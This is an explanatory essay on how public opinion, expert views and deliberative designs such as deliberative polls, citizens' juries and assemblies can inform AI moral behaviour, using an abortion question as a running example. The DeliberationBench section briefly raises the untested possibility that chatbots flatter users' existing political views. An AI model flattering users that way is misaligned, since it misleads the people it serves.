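# Combining public input with expert or reflective refinement to guide AI moral judgment

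## Majority opinion, expert judgment and the designs that combine them

Developers of language models have to decide how their systems answer moral questions, and researchers have proposed several ways for the public to take part in that decision. One family of methods starts with ordinary people's views and tries to improve them before they reach a model. Participants may read a briefing and argue with one another, correct inconsistencies in their own judgments, or say which of two values they find wiser. In some designs an algorithm picks out statements that opposing groups both accept, and in others an AI model drafts a text on the group's behalf. Some of these methods come from machine learning and others from political science, including citizens' juries and deliberative polls, which governments and universities have run for decades. The simpler alternatives are to take a vote or ask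 experts.

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, use a case that shows the difficulty with both. A user tells a chatbot that she is a Christian girl considering an abortion, and asks what she should do. Even a refusal is a reply, so someone has to decide what a good answer attends to. The answer could promote left-wing or right-wing abortion policy. It could apply a rule, such as following the word of a religious leader, or appeal to a broad value such as freedom or tradition. Klingefjord and colleagues prefer more specific guidance, which they collected from members of the public. One suggestion was to encourage her to make her own choice without imposing any other agenda. Another was to help her find people in her life with more wisdom and experience. Although the first suggestion comes from the political left and the second from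 the right, a single answer could follow both.

Suppose the developer put the matter to the American public instead. *Dobbs' Lasting Impact on Abortion* (Hogenboom-Jones, 2026) reports a May 2026 Gallup poll in which a plurality of 49% called abortion morally acceptable, 41% called it morally wrong and 8% said it depends on the situation. Answers varied widely by sex and party, with 56% of women but 39% of men calling it acceptable, and 73% of Democrats but 18% of Republicans. In the same poll, 53% identified as pro-choice and 42% as pro-life, yet only 48% wanted abortion to be legal in all or most circumstances, while 49% wanted it legal in few or none. Anyone looking for a majority on either side could therefore get closer to one by choosing the wording. The poll also doesn't answer the girl's question, because she wants help with a decision and respondents were asked about abortion in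 general.

Critics of majority rule complain that majorities are often uninformed and sometimes oppressive. A poll collects raw opinion, meaning what people answer when asked once, without added information, discussion or reflection. On oppression, *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with human aspirations instead of human flaws, points out that majorities have endorsed discriminatory norms that failed by their own moral terms. But if a developer designs a model to resist prevailing prejudice, critics might accuse it of failing to represent human values because it rejects attitudes that many people hold, according to *Justice After Identity* (2026).

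A panel of ethicists would probably return a clearer verdict. Of 824 American bioethicists who answered a survey, 87% judged abortion ethically permissible, though the question differs from Gallup's, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. Some ethicists see no problem in such a gap between the profession and the public. *Bioethics Should Not Seek to Reflect Public Opinion* (Gregg, 2024), a response to the same survey, takes the position in its title. Joseph Meaney of the National Catholic Bioethics Center, quoted in Catholic World Report's *Gallup poll* (2026), likewise said that what is right is not necessarily popular. But the Catholic Church condemns abortion, and a panel of Meaney's colleagues would presumably advise the girl differently from a panel of typical bioethicists, so the answer depends largely on who picks the experts.

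That is one reason people dispute the authority of experts whom nobody elected. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026), a legal critique of the principles that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, grants that the company took the work seriously but argues that intellectual labour does not confer democratic authority. Klingefjord and colleagues have a more practical worry, that a developer who selects experts in advance cannot discover expertise it did not think to look for. On this question, the relevant knowledge may belong to women who have faced the decision themselves. More knowledge may not settle the matter either. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains how that company writes its rules for model behaviour, says that an AI system's intelligence alone does not determine which trade-offs to make between values, and the same seems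 true of ethicists.

### How human judgments reach a language model

Votes and expert opinions affect a chatbot only after someone turns them into training material. The most common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which paid raters rank two or more answers to the same prompt. Developers use the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher.

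The scores come from a statistical assumption about the raters. Many versions of RLHF rely on the Bradley-Terry model, as Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, note in their account of training a language model on principles from the public. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

In an invented example, answer A sets out the girl's options without comment, answer B urges her to talk to her pastor, and 60% of raters prefer A. The reward model fits this with a score gap of about 0.4, the natural logarithm of 60/40. If 95% had preferred A, the gap would be about 2.9. A scores higher in both cases, and the harder the developer trains for score, the closer the chatbot comes to giving answer A every time. The 40% who preferred B end up with almost as little influence on its answers as a 5%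 minority would. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes the risk that merging ratings into one reward model leads to "algorithmic erasure" of minority perspectives.

RLHF resembles majority voting, but Klingefjord and colleagues describe the voters as a small set of paid contractors who take instructions from an even smaller set of employees. *Position* says more bluntly that a model "aligned to aggregate preference" is in practice aligned to whichever preferences happened to be sampled within the annotation budget.

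The other route is constitutional training, in which developers write principles in ordinary language in a document called a constitution. In the original version, a language model reads a principle, compares two answers and picks the one that fits better. These comparisons replace human rankings. The method has since broadened. Anthropic says in its 2026 account of Claude's new constitution that Claude uses the text to construct several kinds of training data, including example conversations and rankings of possible responses.

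*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks Claude to respect a user's right to make decisions about her own life, and also to give weight to her long-term flourishing. On divisive subjects, Claude should try to represent several perspectives where moral consensus is lacking, and should generally not volunteer political opinions. In the girl's case, these principles rule out lecturing her in either direction. They leave open how much weight her wellbeing should have if it seems to conflict with her stated wishes, and whether her faith should shape the advice. Earlier constitutions were short lists, and Klingefjord and colleagues objected that nobody could tell which vague principle applied where. The 2026 document is far longer and explains its reasons, but by design it leaves most such weighing to the model's judgment.

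Either route can be used with any content, which leaves open who supplies it. Anthropic sought feedback on its constitution from outside experts. At OpenAI, dozens of employees have written parts of the Model Spec, and a group from across the company approves the final text. Both companies have also experimented with public deliberation, but *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) found that, as of May 2026, the labs still wrote the policies and neither had fully incorporated the results into its models.

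### Refinement in six steps

Refinement is any step that changes or filters raw opinion, including informing people, having them discuss the issue, correcting mistakes, judging which values are wiser, and setting rules for selecting some results over others. *Justice After Identity* points to a related idea in philosophy, John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts particular judgments and general principles against each other until they fit. One person can do this alone, but a method for training AI has to work with hundreds of strangers and produce something a computer can use.

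The designs differ a good deal, but each of them takes some form of these six steps:

1. Recruit. The convener, the body that commissions the process and sets its question and rules, decides whose views count and finds lay participants, people who take part as members of the public and not for their professional knowledge.
2. Inform. Participants receive briefing papers or hear from witnesses. For the abortion case this might include medical facts, the law in the girl's state and what different churches teach.
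3. Elicit. Participants state their judgments in a fixed form, which might be a survey answer, a vote on a statement or an account of a choice they once made.
4. Refine. The participants, or a model acting on their material, rework those first judgments.
5. Select. A rule decides which results survive. It may be a simple majority, or it may reward approval from groups that usually disagree.
6. Translate. Developers turn the surviving results into an alignment target, a data structure (a list of principles, for example) from which they can derive an objective for training.

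Informing and selecting also count as refinement in the wide sense, since both alter what the public first said. The fourth step is refinement in a narrower sense, reworking answers that people have already given. Some designs skip or repeat a step. For example, a deliberative poll elicits opinions both before and after informing people.

In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of several prompts and explained their choices. Researchers and a reasoning model then converted the rankings and explanations into proposed changes to the Model Spec, and OpenAI staff adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside. The process included recruitment, elicitation, translation and selection, but participants did not discuss anything with one another. OpenAI acknowledges a related limitation, that people judged differences in behaviour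 in isolation, without weighing one principle against another, and says that better methods would need more context and more time for deliberation.

Huang and colleagues connect the gap to an old division in democratic theory. Social choice theory studies how to combine the preferences people already have, while deliberative theory stresses discussion in which people weigh arguments. Ranking answers for RLHF belongs with social choice. Each design below combines preferences but also adds something else, and the table shows where that comes from.

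| Design | What happens | Who refines | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberative poll | A random sample answers a survey before and after briefing and discussion | Experts and fellow participants | Percentages |
| Citizens' jury or assembly | A small group of lay people hears witnesses and deliberates | Experts and fellow participants | Joint recommendations |
| Correction of individual judgments | Someone revises answers that rest on ignorance or inconsistency | The person alone | Revised judgments |
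| Moral graph | Participants describe what they attend to in a choice, then say which values are wiser | Fellow participants | A graph of values |
| Bridging-based selection | Participants vote on statements, and software finds those that rival groups approve | An algorithm | A ranked list |
| AI-mediated deliberation | A model drafts a statement from the group's views, and the group responds | An AI model | A text |

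The third column lists only the main source of refinement. A language model also writes the stories that participants read when they build a moral graph, and in every design the convener's staff make choices that shape the result. Huang and colleagues list such choices for their own project, including how to define the relevant public and how many statements to keep. Because of choices like these, a company could recruit a perfectly representative sample and still give it nothing important to decide. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) therefore treats collective control as depending on who takes part at which stage, which design decisions are open to them, and how their input influences the outcome.

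### Input and output legitimacy

Critics of expert judgment mostly object to who gets to decide, while critics of majority opinion mostly object to the quality of the decisions. Political scientists distinguish these concerns as input and output legitimacy. In *Problem Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, Scharpf (2006) bases input legitimacy on trust that government responds to the preferences of the governed, and output legitimacy on trust that its policies will generally solve their common problems. He summarizes the two as government "by the people" and "for the people".

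Scharpf cares about legitimacy because it gives people a reason to comply with policies they dislike, even when they could get away with ignoring them. The more important the interests and convictions a policy might violate, the more legitimacy it needs. The analogy with chatbots is loose, since the girl doesn't have to obey the model and can ask a different one. But a model's default behaviour applies to everyone who does not think to change it, and few subjects involve deeper convictions than abortion.

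Klingefjord and colleagues adapt the terms to AI. For them, a process has input legitimacy if participants believe that it drew on an appropriate group and counted the input properly. It has output legitimacy if its results compare well with those of other known processes, look like good compromises among the groups concerned, and can be verified in some way. Scharpf's usage is slightly different. He warns against equating output legitimacy with satisfaction, because he has in mind institutions that can be relied on to serve the common interest in general, even when a particular decision is unpopular. A survey in which participants say they like the result would be some evidence of output legitimacy under Klingefjord and colleagues' definition, but little under Scharpf's.

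A national vote on the girl's question would have strong input legitimacy. Its output legitimacy would be weak, because it would impose a verdict that a large minority consider wrong and tell the model very little about how to talk to her. A panel of ethicists would be weak on input but strong on output. Scharpf traces output-oriented thinking back through the *Federalist Papers* to Montesquieu and Aristotle, who feared tyrannical majorities as well as self-interested rulers. Independent courts and central banks belong to this tradition. But if an independent agency's choices conflict with what voters want for long enough, a legislature can usually reverse them or revoke the agency's independence. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* argues that no democratic body has comparable authority over the principles that AI models follow.

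Scharpf doubts that strength in one kind of legitimacy can fully make up for weakness in the other, so the designs in the table are meant to provide some of each. Careful recruitment supports input legitimacy, and refinement is supposed to support output legitimacy. But refinement can also damage input legitimacy. A participant who changes her mind after reading a briefing on abortion may have learned something or may simply have deferred to whoever wrote it. Klingefjord and colleagues do not use briefings from experts chosen in advance, partly to avoid deciding beforehand whose knowledge counts. Their participants instead read stories written by a language model, and the researchers concede that this leaves the method open to the model's biases.

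## Deliberative polls

The political scientist James Fishkin proposed the deliberative poll in the late 1980s, and the first one took place in Britain in 1994. In a deliberative poll, people answer a survey before and after they learn about an issue and discuss it. According to *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026), Fishkin aimed to estimate the result of a hypothetical poll of informed opinion. Few members of the public will ever study the issue, so the sample studies it for them, under what Fishkin called good conditions. Participants should have different views and hear arguments from both sides, and inequalities between them should not distort the discussion.

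### From the first survey to the last

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has run several deliberative polls on AI with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes the American part of one, an October 2023 forum on chatbots. The polling company YouGov interviewed 4,082 adults from its online panel, of whom 1,357 said they would be interested in taking part. The organizers invited 968 of them and put the other 389 in a control group that would answer both surveys without attending. Of those invited, 393 came. People had volunteered for YouGov's panel and then again for the event, so the sample was only loosely random. YouGov weighted the answers to match the population by age, gender, race and education.

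Participants receive briefing materials that describe each proposal and give arguments for and against it. An advisory committee vets the materials. In 2023 the committee also supplied many of the experts who later answered questions, so it could influence what participants learned through both the materials and the experts. If a poll dealt with the Christian girl who asks a chatbot about abortion, a Catholic ethicist and an abortion-rights lawyer might both sit on the committee. They would have to agree on a fair account of the issue before participants saw the materials.

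Participants then meet in small groups, typically of 5 to 12 people according to *Beyond Polarization* (2026), which analyses three Stanford polls. Early polls took place in person, but Meta's forums meet by video. Software manages the queue of speakers, prompts people who have said little to speak, intervenes when someone is uncivil and moves the group through the agenda. Near the end of each discussion, the group settles on questions for a panel of competing experts, who answer them in a plenary session. After several rounds, each participant fills in the survey again in private.

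A deliberative poll ends with each participant answering separately, and nobody asks the group to agree. Citizens' juries, by contrast, write joint recommendations, and *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI mediator that drafts a statement for a whole group. Polls collect separate answers because Fishkin's aim is to estimate what an informed public would think, and that estimate has to include the people who would still disagree. A negotiated text might hide them or favour whoever bargained best. Private answers also let participants change their minds, or refuse to, without explaining themselves.

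The drawback is that the poll produces percentages for proposals that someone else wrote, and participants can't amend or combine them. If the survey asked only whether chatbots should discuss abortion with young people, the answers would be little help in deciding what to tell the girl.

### What the control group identifies

People's opinions also change because of the news, or because they have already answered the same questions once. To allow for this, analysts subtract the change in the control group from the change among participants:

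effect = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)

One proposal in the 2023 forum was that chatbots should use past conversations to improve the user's experience, even without informing the user. On a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support), American participants' average rating fell from 5.11 to 4.15. But the control group's rating also fell, from 5.14 to 4.77. The event's effect was therefore about −0.6 points, and more than a third of the participants' change would probably have happened without it.

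This calculation assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the forum. In the United States, the two groups had similar demographics and gave similar first answers to nearly every question. But only 41% of the people invited to the forum took part, while 61% of the controls completed their second survey, and people willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots may be unusually open to changing their minds about them.

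A control group that does nothing also can't show which part of the event had an effect. Participants read a briefing, talked to strangers and listened to experts, and the comparison measures only the combined effect of all three. This matters to a company that wants to consult the public about AI, because sending out a document is far cheaper than organizing a weekend of discussion.

### Changes in opinion and knowledge

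Some of the best-known deliberative polls found large changes in opinion. In the 1994 British poll on crime, the share of participants who thought sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to fight crime fell from 57% to 38%. In *Considered Opinions*, Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell (2002) also found that participants learned facts about the subject. Researchers have since reported similar gains in knowledge from other polls, including a Danish one on whether to adopt the euro.

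The most prominent American example is America in One Room, which brought 523 registered voters together for a long weekend in 2019 to discuss immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu, Diamond and Bradburn, 2021) compared the participants with a control group and found that Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on many of the most divisive proposals. For example, Republican support for requiring undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to live in the US legally fell from 79% to 40%. Participants also came to dislike the other party less.

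A poll on abortion might not have the same result. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) note in *DeliberationBench* that the evidence of depolarization concerns complex policy questions, not symbolic issues tied to people's identities. Abortion is arguably both a complex policy question and a symbolic issue of this kind.

*Equality of Participation Online Versus Face to Face* (2015) describes a 2012 trial that helps to separate the effect of the briefing from that of the discussion. The American Institutes for Research randomly assigned people to one of four discussion methods or to a group that only received reading materials by email. One of the methods was an online deliberative poll with four 75-minute sessions. In all, 961 people joined a discussion and 377 were in the reading group. Carman and colleagues (2015) analysed the results and found that discussion increased knowledge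 and shifted attitudes about the use of medical evidence more than reading alone did. Each method had a larger effect than reading alone on at least one measure. This is good evidence that the briefing doesn't account for all of the effect, though people may read a document more carefully when they know they will have to discuss it.

The other study had different results. In 2017 the South Korean government asked a panel of 471 citizens whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. The organizers surveyed them before they received any information, after they had studied the materials, and again after a three-day session. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) uses the data to test whether AI agents could stand in for the panel, and finds that they reproduced neither its starting opinions nor its later changes. Among the real panellists who had chosen a side, 57.0% wanted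 to resume construction at first, 59.3% after studying the materials, and 59.2% after the session. The undecided share fell from 36% to 25% and then to 3%. Three days of deliberation hardly changed the balance between the two sides, but helped almost everyone decide. More panellists may have been persuaded to switch sides than these percentages suggest, because switches in opposite directions cancel out.

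### Polls on artificial intelligence

Meta's 2023 forum had 1,545 participants and 1,108 controls in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Chang and colleagues tested 36 proposals in each country and found 30 statistically significant effects in total after subtracting changes in the control groups. Chance alone would have produced about seven. Of the 30 effects, eleven were in Spain and four in the United States.

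The most consistent result was the drop in support for using past conversations without telling the user, which was significant everywhere except Germany. Americans also became more supportive of letting users see and delete their chat history, and of chatbots citing only peer-reviewed science or discussions in major news outlets. The share of Americans who wanted a chatbot to identify itself as a bot in every reply fell from 34% to 19%, with many now preferring occasional reminders.

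Americans changed their opinions less on questions closer to morality. Their average rating for limiting chatbots to friendly companionship, with no romantic relationships, went from 7.50 to 7.55. Stanford's researchers argue that such results still count as considered judgments because participants kept their opinions after hearing the counterarguments. That is reasonable, but the survey doesn't show whether anyone in the group questioned those opinions.

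A later Meta forum, in November 2025, asked 319 Americans about glasses with a built-in AI assistant. The table gives some of the results from Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026).

| Proposal | Support | Average rating (0–10) | Don't know or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses decide for themselves what to capture | 18% → 16% | 3.1 → 2.4 | 13% → 4% |
| Glasses choose what to capture but ask permission first | 41% → 46% | 5.6 → 5.6 | 15% → 4% |
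| Glasses capture only what the user directs | 73% → 86% | 7.9 → 8.6 | 10% → 2% |
| Workplaces and schools decide on use there | 63% → 80% | 6.5 → 7.8 | 7% → 2% |
| No rules for use in public | 36% → 24% | 4.2 → 3.2 | 8% → 0% |

As in South Korea, many people who began without an opinion ended with one, which makes the percentages easy to misread. Support for glasses that ask permission rose by almost five points, for example, but opposition also rose and the average rating did not change. The report uses the control group only to show that its members and the participants were similar at the start, so some of the other changes might have happened without the deliberation.

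Participants ended up better informed about terms and trade-offs than about how the technology works. The share who could say what it means for a language model to hallucinate, or make things up, rose from 38% to 55%, but only 13% could identify the kind of data such models use, hardly more than before. One in five agreed that the discussion platform had sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions.

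Views of AI also improved. The share of Americans who thought it had a positive impact on their lives rose from 50% to 54% during the 2023 forum and from 38% to 47% during the 2025 one. It also rose in all eight other countries where Meta held forums. Perhaps people like AI more as they understand it better. But Meta sells AI products, and a briefing for a forum organized by a trade union might not have had the same effect.

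Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll that had no company behind it. The poll concerned a Colorado law that regulates algorithms used for decisions about people, in areas such as hiring, health care and housing. The sample was 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The lab's summary describes the poll's design and topics but doesn't report how opinions changed. Colorado has since rewritten the law through the act *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions*, but the timing alone isn't evidence that legislators were responding to the poll.

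In November 2025 the lab also worked with Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash to hold a forum on AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. The 503 participants came from the United States and India. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, the organizations that vetted the briefing included two non-profits, the Collective Intelligence Project and the Center for Democracy and Technology, and some vetters also served as experts. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance, but became more open to these uses if the agent had to get approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about their cultural norms instead of guessing. The published summaries don't give percentages for these findings. The lab has planned another forum with more companies for 2026.

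It is hard to find a product that changed as a result. Before the 2023 results came out, a Meta representative told Democracy Technologies that the company's commitment was "very real", although it was still working out how to bring such input into its systems. Broxmeyer (2024) then wrote in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* that Meta was publishing the results so that other companies, researchers and governments could benefit. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists what participants wanted and calls the forum a possible blueprint for further collaboration, but names no changes Meta has made. Cohere's chief AI officer said that the findings underscored the importance of areas the company already focused on. A company can say that about almost any result it likes, so the real test will be whether sponsors act when participants ask for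 something that would cost them money.

### Group polarization

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that discussion can predictably distort opinion through group polarization, in which people who talk mainly with others who share their leaning end up with a more extreme version of it. This happens partly because most of the arguments they hear favor that leaning, and partly because people like to seem at least as committed as those around them.

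In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) had 63 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in groups with others from their own city. The Boulder groups became more liberal on all three issues and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. Opinions within each group also became more alike.

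Fishkin and his colleagues reply that deliberative polls avoid the conditions that produce this result. Organizers put people with different views in the same group, the briefing supplies arguments that the group might not think of, and a moderator stops confident speakers from taking over. The private final survey, which defenders also mention, can't be sufficient protection, because the Colorado participants became more extreme even in their anonymous answers. The mixture of people and the balanced materials probably matter more.

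The best evidence for the reply comes from Luskin, Sood, Fishkin and Hahn (2022), who in *Deliberative Distortions?* examined 2,601 pairings of a small group with an issue from 21 deliberative polls. They found no routine or strong movement towards the extremes and, if anything, a slight tendency towards moderation. In *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) attribute such moderation to exposure to diverse perspectives and the need to justify one's views, rather than to pressure to conform. Hewitt and colleagues likewise found that the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale across the questions they took from four American polls.

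A smaller gap between parties doesn't rule out group polarization, because both parties could move further in the direction the whole group already leaned. The glasses forum somewhat fits this pattern. Average ratings changed significantly on twelve proposals about what the glasses should capture and who should decide how people use them, and on ten of these the average moved further from the midpoint in the direction participants already leaned. Good arguments for the majority's view would produce the same result, and nobody can tell which explanation is right without results for each small group. Still, a mixed group can only supply opposing arguments if some of its members hold opposing views, and on a question where 73% initially agree, a group of eight will have about two people who don't.

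### DeliberationBench

Conversations with chatbots can change people's political opinions, and it is difficult to tell when this is manipulation and when it is learning. DeliberationBench, a benchmark by Hewitt and colleagues, checks whether a chatbot changes its users' opinions in a similar way to how deliberative polls changed their participants' opinions. Using the polls as the standard avoids having to decide which opinions are correct.

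The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. They recruited 4,088 Americans, asked each for their views on one set of related proposals, and had them talk to one of six language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters discussed the proposals, and the rest, a control group, talked about travel. The researchers then measured opinions again and compared the average change for each proposal with the change in the original poll.

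The two sets of changes were positively correlated, both for the America in One Room questions and for those from Meta's 2023 forum. The control group showed no such correlation, so discussing the issue mattered, not simply using a chatbot. The six models had similar effects. Unlike the polls, the chatbots did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together, and users' opinions became slightly more spread out. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may flatter users' existing views more than a stranger from the other party would, but they did not test this.

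Using polls as a standard assumes that deliberation changes people's minds for good reasons, and whether it does is a large question. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that the experts who choose what goes into the briefing can't be neutral. They also point out that the standard comes from Western liberal democracy, that poll results go out of date, and that a chatbot might sometimes inform people better than a poll did. For reasons like these, they do not want developers to train models to match the benchmark.

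The benchmark also depends on how accurately the polls measured the effects of deliberation. Of its 65 proposals, 34 come from Meta's 2023 forum, where the American participants' changes differed significantly from the control group's on only four. Much of the movement that the chatbots are supposed to match may therefore be noise, or change that would have happened without deliberation. Noise would tend to weaken the correlation, as Hewitt and colleagues say, so the true similarity could be greater than it appears. But it also makes the benchmark unreliable for any single question. If a chatbot moved its users one way on romantic relationships with AI and the forum had moved participants slightly the other way, that would be very weak evidence that the chatbot was manipulating them.

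## Citizens' juries and citizens' assemblies

Members of a citizens' jury write recommendations together, unlike participants in a deliberative poll. The Jefferson Center, a non-profit in Minnesota, developed the method in the 1970s. A jury usually has 12 to 25 lay people who meet for several days, hear witnesses and discuss the evidence. A citizens' assembly is a larger version, often spread over several weekends. Both are minipublics, small groups chosen by lot to resemble a population.

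### From the charge to the recommendations

The convener first writes a charge, the question that the jury has to answer. The charge for two British juries in 2019 was "Should AI systems give an explanation, even if that results in less accurate decisions?" A charge limits what jurors can conclude. This one presupposes that explanations reduce accuracy, though in their study of the two juries, *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that simple models are sometimes as accurate as complex ones.

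An oversight panel then checks the organizers' plans. The British panel had three members who knew the subject but had no stake in the verdict. They looked for bias in the scenarios, presentations, questionnaires and planned activities. Over five days, the jurors heard and questioned witnesses, and argued in small groups and as a full jury. At the end, they wrote a report in their own words.

In the final vote, some juries accept a simple majority, while others require a supermajority, such as 80%, so that no recommendation passes with the support of one side alone. Jurors who lose a vote can sometimes add a minority statement explaining why they disagree.

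Suppose a developer asked a jury how a chatbot should answer the Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Jurors could write that the chatbot should leave the decision to her and suggest that she talk to someone she trusts, and they could add exceptions, for example if that person might hurt her. They could also give reasons, which would help the developer with the next case, such as a boy thinking of leaving his family's religion. A percentage from a poll gives much less guidance about cases it didn't cover.

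However, juries measure opinion badly. They rarely have a control group, and readers can't tell from a jointly written text who changed their mind and who gave in because time was running out. In a jury of 18, a single vote accounts for more than five percentage points. Organizers can recover some of the lost information by holding secret votes on fixed questions as well as asking for a report, as the British organizers did.

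### Accuracy and explanation in AI decisions

The British juries met in Manchester and Coventry, with 18 jurors in each. Organizers selected them from 451 applicants to resemble the English population, including in their prior views on automated decisions. The jurors compared three hypothetical AI systems. System A could explain its reasoning in full but was less accurate than a human expert. System B was as accurate as an expert and could identify which factors had mattered, but not how. System C was more accurate than any expert and gave almost no explanation.

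Jurors chose among the systems in four scenarios: diagnosing strokes, matching donor kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and assessing offenders in the criminal justice system. The table gives the combined votes that van der Veer and colleagues report for the two juries.

| Scenario | A: full explanation | B: partial explanation | C: highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
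| Kidney transplant | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In medicine, the jurors thought a more accurate system would save lives and waste fewer kidneys. They also noted that doctors don't usually explain to stroke patients how they reached the diagnosis. In recruitment, accuracy seemed less important because there may be no single best person for a job, while an explanation could help a rejected applicant do better next time. The criminal justice scenario caused the most passionate debate. Jurors wanted offenders to know what they needed to change, and many worried that a system would learn from biased records, though some hoped AI would correct the biases of police officers.

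Doctors seem to want explanations more than these jurors did. In a survey of 170 physicians, 88% preferred AI that could explain itself. But the survey didn't ask them to trade accuracy for explanations, so it's hard to know whether the two groups really disagree. Physicians also have to answer for their decisions, which gives them another reason to want explanations.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's information rights regulator, helped pay for the juries and used their findings in guidance on explaining AI decisions, which it wrote with the Alan Turing Institute. In the guidance, the two bodies tell organizations to consider the context in which they use AI, which fits the jurors' view that no one rule suits every setting.

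### How far witnesses sway a jury

Jurors in a citizens' jury learn most of what they know about the subject from witnesses, and the organizers generally choose all of them. In a court, each side calls its own witnesses. For the British juries, a social enterprise called Citizens' Juries c.i.c. decided what the jurors needed to know, wrote a brief for witnesses and recruited them.

It used impartial witnesses, who gave a balanced account of the subject, and partial witnesses, who argued for a position. A jury on the girl's question might hear from a doctor about the medical risks of abortion, and from a priest and an abortion-rights campaigner who each want the chatbot to take a particular position. Jurors who know which witnesses are partial can discount their advocacy. They will find it harder to notice that an impartial witness has left something out, so the oversight panel reviewed witnesses'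 briefs and slides in advance.

The choice of witnesses may have affected the votes, which van der Veer and colleagues list as a limitation. In the medical scenarios, the witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from the Stroke Association, a charity. In the other two scenarios, they were recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the system rather than be judged by it. Hearing from a patient who needs a kidney may have led jurors to favour accuracy, so part of the gap between medicine and the other settings may come from who spoke. However, hearing from a rejected job applicant might have made jurors even keener on explanations, which would have widened the gap.

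The recruitment scenario suggests that witnesses don't fully determine a jury's verdict. The Manchester jurors divided equally among the three systems, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose system B. Both juries heard the same presentations and had the same two facilitators, so the difference must come from the jurors themselves, their conversations or chance. These two juries can't show how much a verdict depends on the choice of witnesses. To measure that directly, researchers would need to give the same question to several juries with different witnesses, which would be expensive at five days per jury.

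A cheaper safeguard is to let jurors call additional witnesses, because people often don't know what they need to ask until they have heard the first experts. But jurors can't compel anyone to attend, as members of an American assembly found in 2026.

### Snohomish County

In 2025 the council of Snohomish County, north of Seattle, voted 3–1 to hold a civic assembly, another name for a citizens' assembly. According to a local newspaper editorial, The Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots* (2026), two councilmembers suggested AI as the subject after journalists reported that nearby cities were using chatbots to write speeches, policy documents and replies to residents. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* calls it the first American assembly on AI policy. The league's Civic Genius program ran the assembly and selected 40 residents by lot from those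 who answered 15,000 letters.

Published accounts give different figures for the assembly's size because some people dropped out. Greene Barrett's *A New Way to Hear from the Public* reports that 32 people came on the first day and 29 took part in the final recommendations. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* puts their combined time at more than 1,000 hours over three weekends in May and June 2026.

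KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) describes the process in the most detail. On the first weekend, participants listened to experts and reviewed a list of AI tools the county already used, including license plate readers and a system that helps 911 operators decide what to ask. Some were surprised by how long the list was. On the second weekend, they acted out scenes such as a caller trying to report a heart attack to an obtuse automated operator. They then wrote proposals and stuck them on the walls for others to annotate. One group wanted the county to stop using any system with an error rate above 15%, and others thought the limit should be 5%.

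The speakers included academics, a former prime minister of Norway and several people with ties to the technology industry. Among them were the chief executive of Civic Marketplace, a company that later supported Greene Barrett's favorable article about the assembly, and a city councilmember who also works for Dell. No county employees spoke. Several participants asked why they couldn't hear from the people they were writing rules for, and a councilmember had recommended sending staff from the IT department. The county executive's office replied that it had kept employees away to protect the independence of the process. Keeping them away did protect participants from pressure by the county, but participants learned less about the county's work than about AI in general.

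On the last day, participants voted anonymously on their phones, and a recommendation needed 80% support to pass. They approved 35 of more than 50. The single unanimous recommendation was that the county should use AI only where it is the best solution, which is vague enough that few people would object. But some specific proposals also received over 95%. One would require the county to tell residents immediately when they are dealing with an AI system. Another would require an employee to check any algorithmic outcome that harms a resident and to offer a way to appeal. The assembly also asked for a human oversight board of technical experts, residents and county staff.

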